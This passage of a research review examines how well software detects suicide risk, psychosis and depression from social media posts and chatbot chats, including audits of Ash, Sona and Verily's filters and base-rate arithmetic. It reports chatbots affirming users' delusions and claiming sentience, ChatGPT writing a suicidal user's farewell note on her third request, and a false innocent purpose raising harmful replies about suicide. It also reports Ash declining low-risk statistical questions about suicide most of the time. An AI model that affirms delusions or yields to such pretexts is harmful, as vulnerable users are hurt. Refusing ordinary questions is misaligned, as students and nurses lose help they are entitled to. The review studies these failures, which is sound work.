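The model was not specific to depression either. It explained slightly more of the variation in generalized anxiety (4.1%) and schizotypy (3.5%), a set of traits related to psychosis, than in depression. Heavy use of "I" and "me", often described as a marker of depression, was more closely associated with compulsive and intrusive thoughts once the researchers separated the overlapping symptoms. *Head versus heart* found a similar overlap in Facebook posts, where 27 of the 31 word categories associated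 with loneliness were also associated with depression.

Kelley's method may have missed some of the signal because it counted words in fixed categories and the average participant had written only about 230 tweets. But even among the quarter of participants with the most text, the model explained only about 4% of the variation. The questionnaires measured symptoms only once, whereas the tweets covered the previous year, so the study could not show whether language changed as someone became ill.

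### Posts linked to medical records

Medical records show when a patient was diagnosed, so researchers can examine posts written beforehand. In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) studied 683 emergency department patients, 114 of whom had a recorded diagnosis of depression. A model based only on the language of posts written before the first recorded diagnosis reached an AUC of 0.69. The AUC was 0.72 for posts from the six months just before the diagnosis and 0.62 for posts from a six-month period ending three months before it.

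This result is better than Kelley's, and the rise toward the date of diagnosis would fit a worsening condition reflected in the posts. But people often receive a diagnosis long after they become depressed. The topic most strongly linked to a later diagnosis contained words like "hospital", "pain" and "surgery". People who see doctors more often also have more chances to be diagnosed, so the model may partly have detected contact with medical care.

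Eichstaedt and colleagues found that their model was about as accurate as screening questionnaires, but the comparison probably makes the model look better than it should. The questionnaire figures came from a separate study of older adults, which also compared the answers with diagnoses in insurance records. If a questionnaire correctly identified someone whom no doctor had diagnosed, that study counted the result as an error.

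Detecting a crisis is also different from detecting a diagnosis. *Detecting relapse in youth with psychotic disorders* (Birnbaum, Ernala and colleagues, 2019) came closer to detecting crises, using 52,815 Facebook posts from 51 patients who had been hospitalized for a psychotic relapse. The model was trained on posts from healthy months, then tested on 49 months that preceded a relapse and 71 that did not. The paper reports a "specificity of 0.71", but it treats health as the condition to detect, so this figure is what is usually called sensitivity. The model flagged 71% of the months before a relapse, but also 62% of the healthy months, and only 44% of its alerts were correct. Since 41% of the tested months preceded a relapse, an alert added almost no information.

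The researchers argue that many of the apparent false alarms were correct. They had clinical notes for 20 of the months counted as false alarms, and the notes for 18 of them recorded psychotic symptoms. This suggests that hospitalization is too crude a standard for judging the model's accuracy. But they did not report how often notes recorded symptoms in healthy months that the model did not flag. Patients may also be more likely to see a clinician, and so to have notes, when they are unwell.

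Private messages also seem more useful for identifying who is ill than for telling when a crisis is near. Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness*, analyzed 3.4 million Facebook messages, along with images, from 223 people. Their models separated healthy volunteers from patients with mood disorders with an AUC of 0.77 and from patients with schizophrenia or related disorders with an AUC of 0.76. They separated the two patient groups from each other with an AUC of 0.72, so the language was somewhat specific to the type of disorder. But models given three months of data at a time did little better just before a first hospitalization than more than a year earlier. Swearing and angry language became more distinctive as admission approached, but not enough to improve the models' overall performance.

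### Posts before a suicide attempt

Very few datasets link posts to dated suicide attempts. *Exploratory Analysis of Social Media Prior to a Suicide Attempt* (Coppersmith, Ngo and colleagues, 2016) compared the tweets of people who had attempted suicide with those of matched users. In 2021, several teams tried to predict attempts within 30 days or six months from the same set of tweets. *Using Psychologically-Informed Priors for Suicide Prediction in the CLPsych 2021 Shared Task* reports AUCs from 0.68 to 0.84 on unseen data. The range is wide partly because the dataset was small.

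*Learning Models for Suicide Prediction from Social Media Posts* (Wang et al., 2021) reports an F1 score of 0.741 for the 30-day task and an F2 score, which gives more weight to sensitivity, of 0.833. These scores imply a sensitivity of about 91% and a positive predictive value of about 63%. If half of the people in the test had attempted suicide, the model must also have flagged about 54% of those who hadn't, and flagging everyone would have given the same F2 score.

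Direct statements of suicidal thoughts are probably more informative than general language. *Machine Learning–Based Suicide Risk Prediction Model for Suicidal Trajectory on Social Media* cites research linking suicidal posts to attempts and to deaths. But these statements can help identify only people who post them.

### Whose depression shows in their posts?

Language markers can also work for one group and fail for another. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, studied 868 Facebook users in the United States, half Black and half White, matched by age and gender. All completed a standard depression questionnaire. More severe depression was associated with more use of "I" among White participants but not Black participants. The same was true of five negative topics, including worthlessness and despair.

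The predictions of a model trained on White participants' posts had a correlation of 0.39 with depression scores for other White participants but only 0.13 for Black participants. The model explained about 15% of the variation in scores in the first group and 2% in the second. When a model was trained on Black participants' posts instead, the correlation for Black participants was still 0.13, so the problem is not just that earlier datasets contained too few Black users.

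A detector that relied on these markers could miss depressed Black users. It could also wrongly flag Black users who are not depressed, because Black participants used "I" more often whether or not they were depressed.

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features they did not examine, such as tone of voice. Rai told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, that the model might need more data or that stigma might keep people from showing signs of depression online. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, also attributes the result to the setting, because Facebook posts are public and people who face racism may have more reason to keep mental illness private. Repeating the study with text messages or chatbot conversations could help test this explanation,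 since a stronger link between language and depression in private text would support it.

Culture matters too, although the evidence is more limited. Kelley and colleagues note that most research covers English-speaking countries and that people in China and India use social media differently, for example by posting more questions. The studies of Spanish and Chinese posts described earlier still relied on proxy labels. They can't show whether a marker of depression carries over between cultures, because the groups they compare may differ mainly in their willingness to discuss depression.

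### What large language models have changed

Large language models can use context that word counts miss, so they should less often misclassify a phrase like "mental screenshot" as a sign of mental illness. But they can't recover information that isn't in the text, as with the patient who wrote about travel and hobbies. Their ability to identify people in crisis also depends on the labels, which studies from 2025 and 2026 have improved much less than the classifiers.

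Some researchers now use a language model to produce the labels. *BanglishDepYT* (2026) used one to label 101,000 Bengali YouTube comments as depressive or not, and kept the 95% in which the model was most confident. On 1,000 comments that people had also labeled, the model agreed with them 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The human labels are uncertain too. The annotators in *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025) sorted posts into four levels of suicide risk and agreed with each other with a kappa of only 0.56. Their "attempt" category covered past attempts, so it could include someone who has since recovered.

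In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), practicing psychiatrists graded the severity of Reddit posts. Their grades are better labels for the posts, but the psychiatrists had no contact with the writers.

*Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on score differences between forums as evidence that its scores for 469,692 Reddit posts are valid. But a system that recognized only the topic would also give a depression forum higher scores than most other forums.

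Two studies try the harder task of predicting suicidal thoughts before people disclose them. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) labels everything a user wrote before their first post in a suicide support forum as a positive case. On average, these users wrote ten posts beforehand and first posted in the forum within a day and a half of the last one. *Reading Between the Signs* (2025) withholds any post that mentions suicide or self-harm and predicts whether an adolescent will write one later. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.73.

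Removing the explicit posts makes it harder for a model to succeed by recognizing the topic. But the models in both studies still predict disclosure. Someone who has been suicidal for months counts as a case only after posting about it, and someone who attempts suicide without ever posting about it counts as a non-case.

*Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) still lists proxy labels and the lack of proper control groups as common limitations of the literature. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) concludes that researchers have done little to test whether these models can predict later outcomes or tell one disorder from another.

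### When a weak signal is enough

Supporters of this research can reply that much of it was never meant to inform decisions about individuals. Kelley and colleagues point out that small effects are normal in psychiatry. For example, childhood adversity, a well-established risk factor, predicts mental health problems at age 18 with an AUC of only 0.58. A weak link can still help researchers test theories about how depression develops.

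Weak signals can also be useful for monitoring populations, because random errors tend to cancel in large groups. Suppose average depression scores in a country rise by a fifth of a standard deviation. If a language score correlates with depression at 0.16, as in Kelley's study, its average would rise by about 0.03 standard deviations. Nobody could detect such a small change in one person, but comparing 15,000 people before the rise with 15,000 after it would usually reveal it.

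This calculation assumes that language varies with depression over time as it does across people, and that words keep their meaning. It also assumes that errors are random, which Rai's results contradict. Given the correlations in that study, the same rise in depression would move the average language score by about 0.08 standard deviations among White users and 0.03 among Black users. Health officials who relied on the score would see only about a third as much change among Black users as among White users, and collecting more posts would not correct the bias.

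## What can conversations with chatbots show about a user's risk?

Social media posts reveal little about distress that the writer wants to hide, but some people tell chatbots things in private conversations that they tell nobody else.

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked in health policy, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, best friend and therapist had not known that she was suicidal. Months later, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), an NPR story, reports that she had instructed the chatbot to act as a therapist called Harry and told it about her suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT advised her to seek professional help and gave her the number of a crisis line.

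### Why people might tell a chatbot

Many people hide suicidal thoughts from professionals. *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians* (Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 6,770 adults in 12 countries, all of whom had had suicidal thoughts. The share who said they had ever denied or concealed these thoughts from a clinician ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States. *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (2023), a meta-analysis of 94 studies, estimates that 45.9% of people with suicidal thoughts or behavior had told anyone. The share was lower among people who died by suicide.

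Clinicians' questions also miss many people who die by suicide. Most people who die this way had denied suicidal thoughts when doctors asked in the preceding weeks and months, according to Cambridge University Press' *Suicidal thoughts not a reliable warning of suicide*. AusDoc's *Landmark study shakes long-held view on risks of suicide ideation*, which draws on the same analysis of 71 studies, puts the share at about 60%. Some of these people may have answered truthfully, since suicidal thoughts can rise and fade within hours.

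People often hide suicidal thoughts out of fear. Of 66 therapy clients who had hidden such thoughts from their therapist, 70% feared practical consequences, chiefly involuntary hospitalization (*It is never okay to talk about suicide*, 2020). A chatbot may seem safer because it can't commit anyone to a hospital. But it would seem less safe if users learned that a disclosure could lead to a phone call, and they might then withhold the disclosures a detector needs.

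There is less evidence that people prefer to confide in chatbots. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a US survey of people aged 12 to 21, found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice and that 63.3% of those users had told nobody about it. A smaller survey, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, found that of 42 students who had used chatbots this way and had been in therapy, 35 had not told their therapist. Both surveys show that people often keep their chatbot use private, but not that they tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts.

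Heo, McBride and colleagues (*Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, 2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would turn if they had suicidal thoughts. They were less willing to turn to a chatbot than to friends, family or professionals. But after the researchers accounted for general willingness to seek help, people who were more inclined to use a chatbot were less inclined to contact friends. Chats may therefore matter most for a minority who confide in few other people, though the sample is small and intentions only weakly predict what people do in a crisis.

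### What OpenAI's estimates count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in any one week, about 0.15% of active users show explicit signs in their chats that they may be planning or intending suicide. About 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. If ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, the first group is 1.35 million people, as MPR News calculates, and the second is 630,000.

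OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, and that 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes hints and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The suicide and psychosis categories overlap, so adding them would count some users twice.

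To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, asked outside experts to review them, and measured how many conversations matched. The company doesn't give its system's sensitivity or specificity, but acknowledges in a footnote that finding a useful share of true cases means accepting some false positives. Because these signs are so rare, a tiny error rate can change the estimate substantially. Suppose 50 of 100,000 users show real signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 40 of them but also flags 30 of the other 99,950. The estimate would be 0.07%, even with a specificity of 99.97%. If the system wrongly flagged 60 users, the estimate would rise to 0.10%, although the number with real signs would be the same.

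Even a perfect count of these signs would not give the rate of illness among users. It would miss someone with psychosis who asks ChatGPT only for recipes, and it might include someone describing a past episode. Asking people directly gives very different numbers. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports screening results for 624 adults who had volunteered to try Sona, a mental health chatbot. On a standard questionnaire, 13% reported at least some thoughts in the past two weeks of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. That question covers much more than planning or intent, and the volunteers aren't typical ChatGPT users, but the difference shows how much estimates depend on what researchers count.

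OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly and that later estimates might not be comparable with them. NPR still cited the 2025 suicide figure in August 2026.

### How a system reads a conversation

A company can check each message for risk, assess the whole conversation, or have a person review what the software has flagged. Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, starts with single messages. A fast model flags any message that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model then removes false alarms. If the second model confirms the risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns. These models work separately from the chatbot, which can also recognize risk and recommend a crisis line.

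Sona relies more on context. After a conversation ends, a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, reads the full transcript and decides whether to alert a clinician, who then tries to contact the user and ask standard screening questions. The model can use earlier messages to interpret later ones, but the alert can't reach the clinician during the chat. A message classifier has less information but can respond immediately.

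Human reviewers can correct some of the software's mistakes, but they only have time to review a limited number of conversations. ChatGPT has an optional feature that alerts a user's trusted contact, and a small team reviews a flagged situation before the alert is sent.

### Near-perfect scores on simulated messages

The health technology company Verily built a filter that detects whether a message expresses a crisis and then identifies the type. The filter is a language model with detailed instructions, and Verily tested it on messages written by language models. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,800 of these messages, half of which expressed a crisis. The crisis messages covered suicide, self-harm, psychosis, violence toward others, abuse, neglect, eating disorders, substance misuse and combinations of these.

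The researchers also used 794 messages related to mental health from a public dataset made by the chip company NVIDIA, and compared their filter with general safety filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA. They treated clinicians' labels as the correct answers for both datasets.

| Filter | Verily messages: sensitivity / specificity | NVIDIA messages: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% / 99.2% | 98.2% / 85.9% |
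| OpenAI | 41.9% / 99.9% | 88.2% / 89.9% |
| NVIDIA | 75.9% / 75.6% | 90.7% / 88.6% |

Verily's filter missed nine crisis messages and raised seven false alarms on Verily's own dataset, but its rate of false alarms was about 18 times as high on the NVIDIA messages. The choice of non-crisis messages probably explains much of the difference. Those in Verily's dataset were about topics such as appointments, insurance and test results, which are easy to tell apart from a crisis. Ordinary talk about mental health is harder to tell apart from a crisis, and Verily's filter lost its advantage in specificity when the filters had to make that distinction.

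Most of the crisis messages were also easy to recognize. About 91% expressed the risk directly, and the two clinicians who labeled the dataset agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99. The annotators in the previous section who sorted Reddit posts by level of suicide risk reached only 0.56. Because the clinicians hardly ever disagreed, the dataset probably contains few ambiguous messages, which are harder for a filter to classify.

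OpenAI's filter had low sensitivity on the Verily messages partly because the general filters did not cover all of Verily's crisis types. Eight of the nine authors worked for Verily. They acknowledge that safety filters fail more often in conversations than on single messages. They also project that if 2% of messages expressed a crisis, more than a quarter of their filter's alerts would be wrong, even if it were as accurate as it was on its own dataset.

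### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, tested Ash on conversations with real users. They sampled 10,000 conversations each from September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. A language model, which they call the judge, checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. If the judge flagged a conversation that Ash's message classifier had missed, two psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled any disagreement.

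| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's readings needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed risk | 45 | 35 |
| Chatbot had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 |

The classifier missed 80 conversations in which psychologists confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury. In 77 of them, the chatbot had recommended a crisis line. The other three involved self-injury without suicidal intent. One contained an ambiguous abbreviation near the end, and in another the user had promised to contact someone. In the third, the chatbot calmed the user without giving a crisis line number, although the user had received crisis resources a week earlier and received them again three days later.

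Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. But psychologists rejected 264 of those conversations and never reviewed another 456 because the classifier had already caught them. The chatbot was the only remaining safeguard in the other 80, and it failed in 3 of them, or nearly 4%.

The audit also suggests that the classifier is much less sensitive than the whole system. The classifier found at most 85% of the true cases among the conversations that the judge flagged, and a smaller share if any of the 456 conversations it caught were false alarms.

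The September and December counts cannot show whether risk became more or less common, because the researchers changed the flagging rule. In September, one flag in four readings was enough to send a missed conversation to the psychologists. This gave the psychologists more false alarms than they could keep up with, so in December the researchers required three flags. The count fell 61%, from 576 to 224. But the judge had flagged 318 of the September conversations only once or twice, so the December rule would have left 258. The drop from 258 to 224 is 13%, which is small enough to be due to chance. The numbers of confirmed cases aren't comparable either, since September's may include some that the December rule would have left out.

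The judge was also inconsistent. In the September counts, it flagged 231 conversations on only one of its four readings, although the text and instructions were the same each time. A system that reads each conversation once would therefore flag some borderline conversations and miss others by chance.

Clinicians reviewed a random 600 of the 20,000 conversations, without knowing how the judge had classified them, to estimate how many cases it had missed. They found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. Under the December rule, the judge had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, giving it a specificity of 99.2% and a positive predictive value of 55%. The chatbot had given crisis resources in all six.

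With only six cases, the 95% interval for the judge's sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. A judge that caught 54% of cases would still catch all six about once in 40 attempts. The researchers also calculate that the complete system fails to provide resources in at most 0.5% of all conversations. Because only about 1% of the sampled conversations contained any risk, that limit would allow the system to fail in half of the conversations that contained risk.

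If 1% of all 20,000 conversations were true cases, there were about 200, and the classifier missed 80 of them, or 40%. This is only a rough guess because it depends on six cases. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, and users who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who refuse.

### When the same words mean different things

Fiction is one of the hardest cases to interpret. A novelist may ask a chatbot to continue a first-person scene about despair, while a suicidal user may describe their own plans as those of a character. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the chats of 19 people with signs of delusional thinking. The researchers repeatedly revised their software's instructions to help it distinguish roleplay from sincere statements, but it still made mistakes. When two of them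 checked messages it had flagged, they confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. They could not check all of the nearly 400,000 messages by hand, so they don't know how many the software missed.

A question asked for research can also look like a warning sign. When Stamatis and colleagues asked several chatbots 30 questions about suicide, three versions of GPT-5 always answered the ones that clinicians considered least risky, such as requests for statistics. Ash answered these only 5% of the time, which the researchers acknowledge could be sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance. A chatbot that treated every question as suspicious would frustrate students and nurses, but users can lie about their purpose. In another of the team's tests, claiming an innocent purpose raised the share of harmful replies about suicide and self-harm from 0.4% to 10% for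 Ash and from 12.7% to 58.1% for Kimi K2, a Chinese model, but lowered it from 29% to 23% for GPT-5.2.

A message about a suicidal friend contains many of the same words as a message about oneself, and it may also be urgent, but the person in danger is not the user. Dark humor may exaggerate an ordinary bad day or make a real disclosure easier to say. Private codes can express risk in words that look harmless. One Ash user had explained a system of shapes and colors that stood for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the message classifier did not flag the message, but the chatbot recognized its meaning and gave crisis resources.

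A chatbot can ask what the user means, unlike a search engine or a location log. Glasner and colleagues report that Sona had instructions to ask a direct safety question when several indirect signs, such as hopelessness and withdrawal, appeared together. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read Rottenberg's conversations for NPR, said she would have discussed the suicidal thoughts first and asked when they came and what had happened just before. Such questions can resolve much of the ambiguity, but the chatbot, like a clinician, then depends on an honest answer.

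Some risk is visible only across several conversations. Rottenberg used ChatGPT mostly for recipes, job applications and similar tasks, so the signs of danger were scattered among hundreds of pages of ordinary requests. Sona's detector has access to stored memories and summaries of up to five earlier conversations, but it can raise an alert only if there is also evidence in the current one. This prevents an old disclosure from causing alerts indefinitely, but the detector could miss someone who drops one faint hint in each conversation. In a May 2026 post, OpenAI describes giving ChatGPT safety summaries to help with risk that becomes clear only over time, which it calls a "difficult, long-term challenge". That work covers self-harm and harm to others, but not yet psychosis or mania.

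Very long conversations provide more evidence, but a chatbot's safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. ChatGPT twice refused to write a farewell note for Rottenberg, then wrote one when she asked a third time. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its newest models remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations, based on difficult examples about self-harm and suicide. But *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots on 677 histories built from the transcripts of 18 users who reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways associated with such spirals. This behavior also makes detection harder. Ash's chatbot caught most of what its classifier missed, but a chatbot that has started affirming a user's delusion is unlikely to flag it as a symptom.

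### Chat logs from people with delusions or mania

Moore and colleagues collected their 19 logs from users who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. The logs contained 391,562 messages. The researchers developed 28 labels for what users and chatbots wrote and used a language model to apply them. The model labeled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing signs of delusional thinking. All the users expressed a romantic or friendly attachment to the chatbot, and about half of the logs included pseudoscientific theories such as faster-than-light travel.

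These results can't be used to estimate how well a detector would work. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusions and had no comparison group, so the data don't show how often people without delusions write similar messages. Moore and colleagues say their labels aren't meant to be unique to delusional conversations. Many people discuss machine consciousness out of curiosity, and a detector that treated the subject as a symptom would make the same mistake as the social media models that learned to recognize a topic.

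The chatbot also influences what the user writes. In these logs, chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. A user's increasingly strange messages may therefore reflect a worsening illness, the chatbot's encouragement, or both. A personal baseline would be hard to set, because a new version of the chatbot could change how the user writes even if their health stayed the same.

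*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) connects a patient's chats to a medically documented episode. The patient, a man in his 30s, came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behavior. In extracts from his conversations, a chatbot appears to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. The case shows that chats can contain symptoms of mania, but a single case can't establish whether the chats would have given a useful warning.

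Medical records cover more patients but usually contain little of what they wrote to a chatbot. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes described chatbot use that had made their psychosis worse. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, so a detector designed only for people with a known psychotic illness would have missed most of them. But clinicians may ask more about a patient's life at a first episode, which would make chatbot use more likely to appear in those notes.

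Bergson and colleagues write that their prevalence of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates for psychosis and mania, but the similarity is probably a coincidence because the figures measure different things. The 0.013% is the share of mental health patients over more than three years whose notes mention harmful chatbot use. OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of users in one week who show possible signs of illness, whether or not the chatbot contributed, and its 0.01% is a share of messages.

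### Do alerts match what happens to people?

The tests of Ash and Verily's filter measure whether software agrees with clinicians about a text, and such agreement can be high. In Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians and a language model rated how safely a chatbot had responded in 90 simulated conversations. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the model and the clinicians' consensus. But the model was rating the chatbot's behavior, and there were no real users whose later health could confirm the ratings.

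Glasner and colleagues came closer to an independent check, because clinicians contacted the people who triggered the alerts. In the second part of their study, 650 adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety used Sona for 30 days. The software raised 50 alerts about their conversations, and clinicians completed a screening interview after 21 of them. They completed another 50 interviews after alerts from the questionnaire. The paper reports the results of all 71 interviews together: 30 were negative, 40 were positive without current suicidal thoughts, and one was positive with them.

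The questionnaire identified the person with current suicidal thoughts, who had also made concrete plans, so none of the 21 interviews after chat alerts found such thoughts. With so few interviews, the true share of people flagged by chat alerts who have current suicidal thoughts could still be as high as 16%. The missing interviews might have found some, since people in the greatest danger may be the least willing to answer the phone. Thoughts that were present during the chat may also have passed by the time of the call. Positive screens without current thoughts are hard to interpret, because a suicide attempt many years ago is enough for a positive result.

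Glasner and colleagues also tested Sona's detector on written dialogues that experts had labeled. It flagged all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and only 2 of the 309 with no sign of risk. But the comparison group excluded dialogues with weaker warning signs, the ones most likely to cause false alarms. The contrast between these scores and the interviews illustrates that a detector's agreement with experts about a text reveals little about the person's state when someone calls.

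Asking people directly also identified more of those with suicidal thoughts than the chats did. At the start of the second part, 133 of the 650 participants reported some suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire, while the chats triggered only 50 alerts in a month, and one person could trigger several. Clinicians reviewed the available conversations of participants who had reported such thoughts or triggered a chat alert, and found no other active suicidal thoughts that should have triggered one. This suggests that many of these participants never mentioned the thoughts to Sona in a way that called for an alert. Many people still need to be asked about suicidal thoughts before they disclose them, although privacy may encourage some to do so.

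Even perfect detection of suicidal thoughts would predict suicide poorly. In the 71 studies that AusDoc describes, suicidal ideation alone correctly predicted suicide in only 2% of patients. Detecting more of the thoughts people hide from doctors could help identify more of those who die by suicide, but nearly everyone flagged would still survive.

Neither the Ash audit nor the Verily test followed users to see who later attempted suicide, entered a hospital or died. Glasner and colleagues followed their users for 30 days, but mainly by giving them another questionnaire. Some chat logs have a known outcome, including Rottenberg's and one in Moore's collection that ends with the user's suicide. But researchers and journalists obtained those logs because something had already gone wrong. The studies of searches before suicide attempts have the same weakness. Bergson and colleagues call for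 prospective studies that include chat logs. Moore and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers anonymized records of harmful cases, along with records of worrying conversations that led to no reported harm.

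## How often is an alert right when crises are rare?

The language model that checked conversations in the Ash audit caught every confirmed case in a random sample, but nearly half of its alerts were false. The share of alerts that are correct, called the positive predictive value (PPV), depends partly on the base rate, or how common crises are in the monitored group. About 1% of the Ash conversations contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and the base rate is much lower in many other settings.

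### From the base rate to the PPV

Suppose a detector checks N people, and a share b of them are in crisis. It correctly flags sensitivity × b × N people and wrongly flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − b) × N. The PPV is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

PPV = (sensitivity × b) / [sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)]

This is Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. In the rule's shorter odds form, an alert multiplies the odds of a crisis by the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity / (1 − specificity). Stamatis and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.16% for their model, so its likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.0084, or about 119. That is very high, but if only one person in 10,000 is in crisis, an alert raises the odds from 1:9,999 to about 1:84.

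The table applies the same detector to a million conversations or people at three base rates:

| Base rate | True cases, all flagged | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 8,316 | 55% |
| 0.15% | 1,500 | 8,387 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8,399 | 1.2% |

Only the first row matches the conditions of the audit. The other two are illustrations, because nobody has tested this model at those base rates. The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.01% is roughly the share of the general population who die by suicide in a year. The Ash model screened for a broader set of signs than OpenAI's estimate covers, and it did not predict deaths by suicide.

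The number of false alarms hardly changes across the three rows because almost everyone is a non-case in each. Sensitivity is already perfect, so improving it isn't an option. At a base rate of 0.15%, specificity would have to be about 99.85% for half of the alerts to be right, which means cutting false alarms from 8.4 to 1.5 per 1,000 non-cases.

It is also hard to show that a detector is that specific. With five errors in 594 conversations, the 95% interval for the Ash model's specificity runs from 98.1% to 99.7%. Over that range, the PPV at a base rate of 1% would be between 35% and 77%, even if the sensitivity were 100%. A detector would have to produce no false alarms in about 2,000 non-cases to establish a specificity of 99.85% with 95% confidence.

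Even a small error rate also produces many false alerts on a big platform. With 900 million weekly users and a base rate of 0.15%, the detector in the second row would raise about 8.9 million alerts a week, 7.5 million of them false. Reviewing every alert for five minutes would require about 18,500 full-time staff.

### The time window, repeated checks and the unit

A base rate always refers to a period. In *Prediction of suicide attempts*, Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022) followed a group of high-risk patients, 12.9% of whom attempted suicide within one month and 22.0% within six. If a clinic had flagged all of them, its PPV would have been 12.9% or 22.0%, depending on whether it waited one month or six before counting an alert as wrong.

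Alerts are most useful when they refer to the next few hours or days, but short windows contain few events. Spittal and colleagues give the example of self-harm after discharge from a psychiatric hospital, where the risk is 6.5% over a year and 2.1% over the first four weeks. A detector with a likelihood ratio of 20 would have a PPV of 58% for the year but only 30% for the four weeks. Those four weeks contain about a third of the year's risk, so a typical four-week period later in the year would have a lower base rate and a lower PPV.

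Checking people repeatedly adds false alarms. If a detector with a specificity of 99.16% scored everyone once a day, people who never had a crisis would trigger an average of about three false alarms a year each. How many people trigger them depends on why the detector makes mistakes. If its errors were independent from day to day, 95% of people without a crisis would trigger at least one false alarm in a year. If its errors always came from the same habits, such as writing dark fiction, all the false alarms would come from fewer than 1% of people, who would each trigger one every day.

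A second check can raise the PPV if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose someone follows up each alert in the second row of the table with an interview that has a likelihood ratio of 10. Among the people who test positive on both, 64% would be true cases, compared with 15% after the first alert alone. Running the same model on the same conversation again is less informative, because an ambiguous phrase may cause the same error each time.

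Specificity also depends on whether a system judges single messages or whole conversations. If a filter has a specificity of 99.2% per message and its errors are independent, there is a 21% chance that it will flag at least one message in a conversation of 30 harmless ones. Its specificity for whole conversations would therefore be only 79%, which makes it less accurate than the Ash model, whose similar figure was measured on whole conversations.

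Counting messages instead of people can also make a PPV look better. Suppose 10 suicidal users each send 20 messages that trigger correct alerts, while 100 other users each trigger one false alarm. Two thirds of the 300 alerts are right, but only 10 of the 110 flagged people, or 9%, are suicidal. The 9% is the relevant figure for deciding whether to contact someone.

### Why an AUC can't provide a PPV

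The AUC compares cases with non-cases in pairs, so it doesn't depend on how many of each there are. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, Simon, Johnson and colleagues (2018) used American health records to build one model for suicide attempts, with an AUC of 0.851, and another for suicide deaths, with an AUC of 0.861. Among patients with scores in the top 5% after a visit to a mental health specialist, 5.4% attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26% died by suicide. The model for deaths ranked patients slightly better, but its alerts were right about a twentieth as often because deaths are much rarer than attempts.

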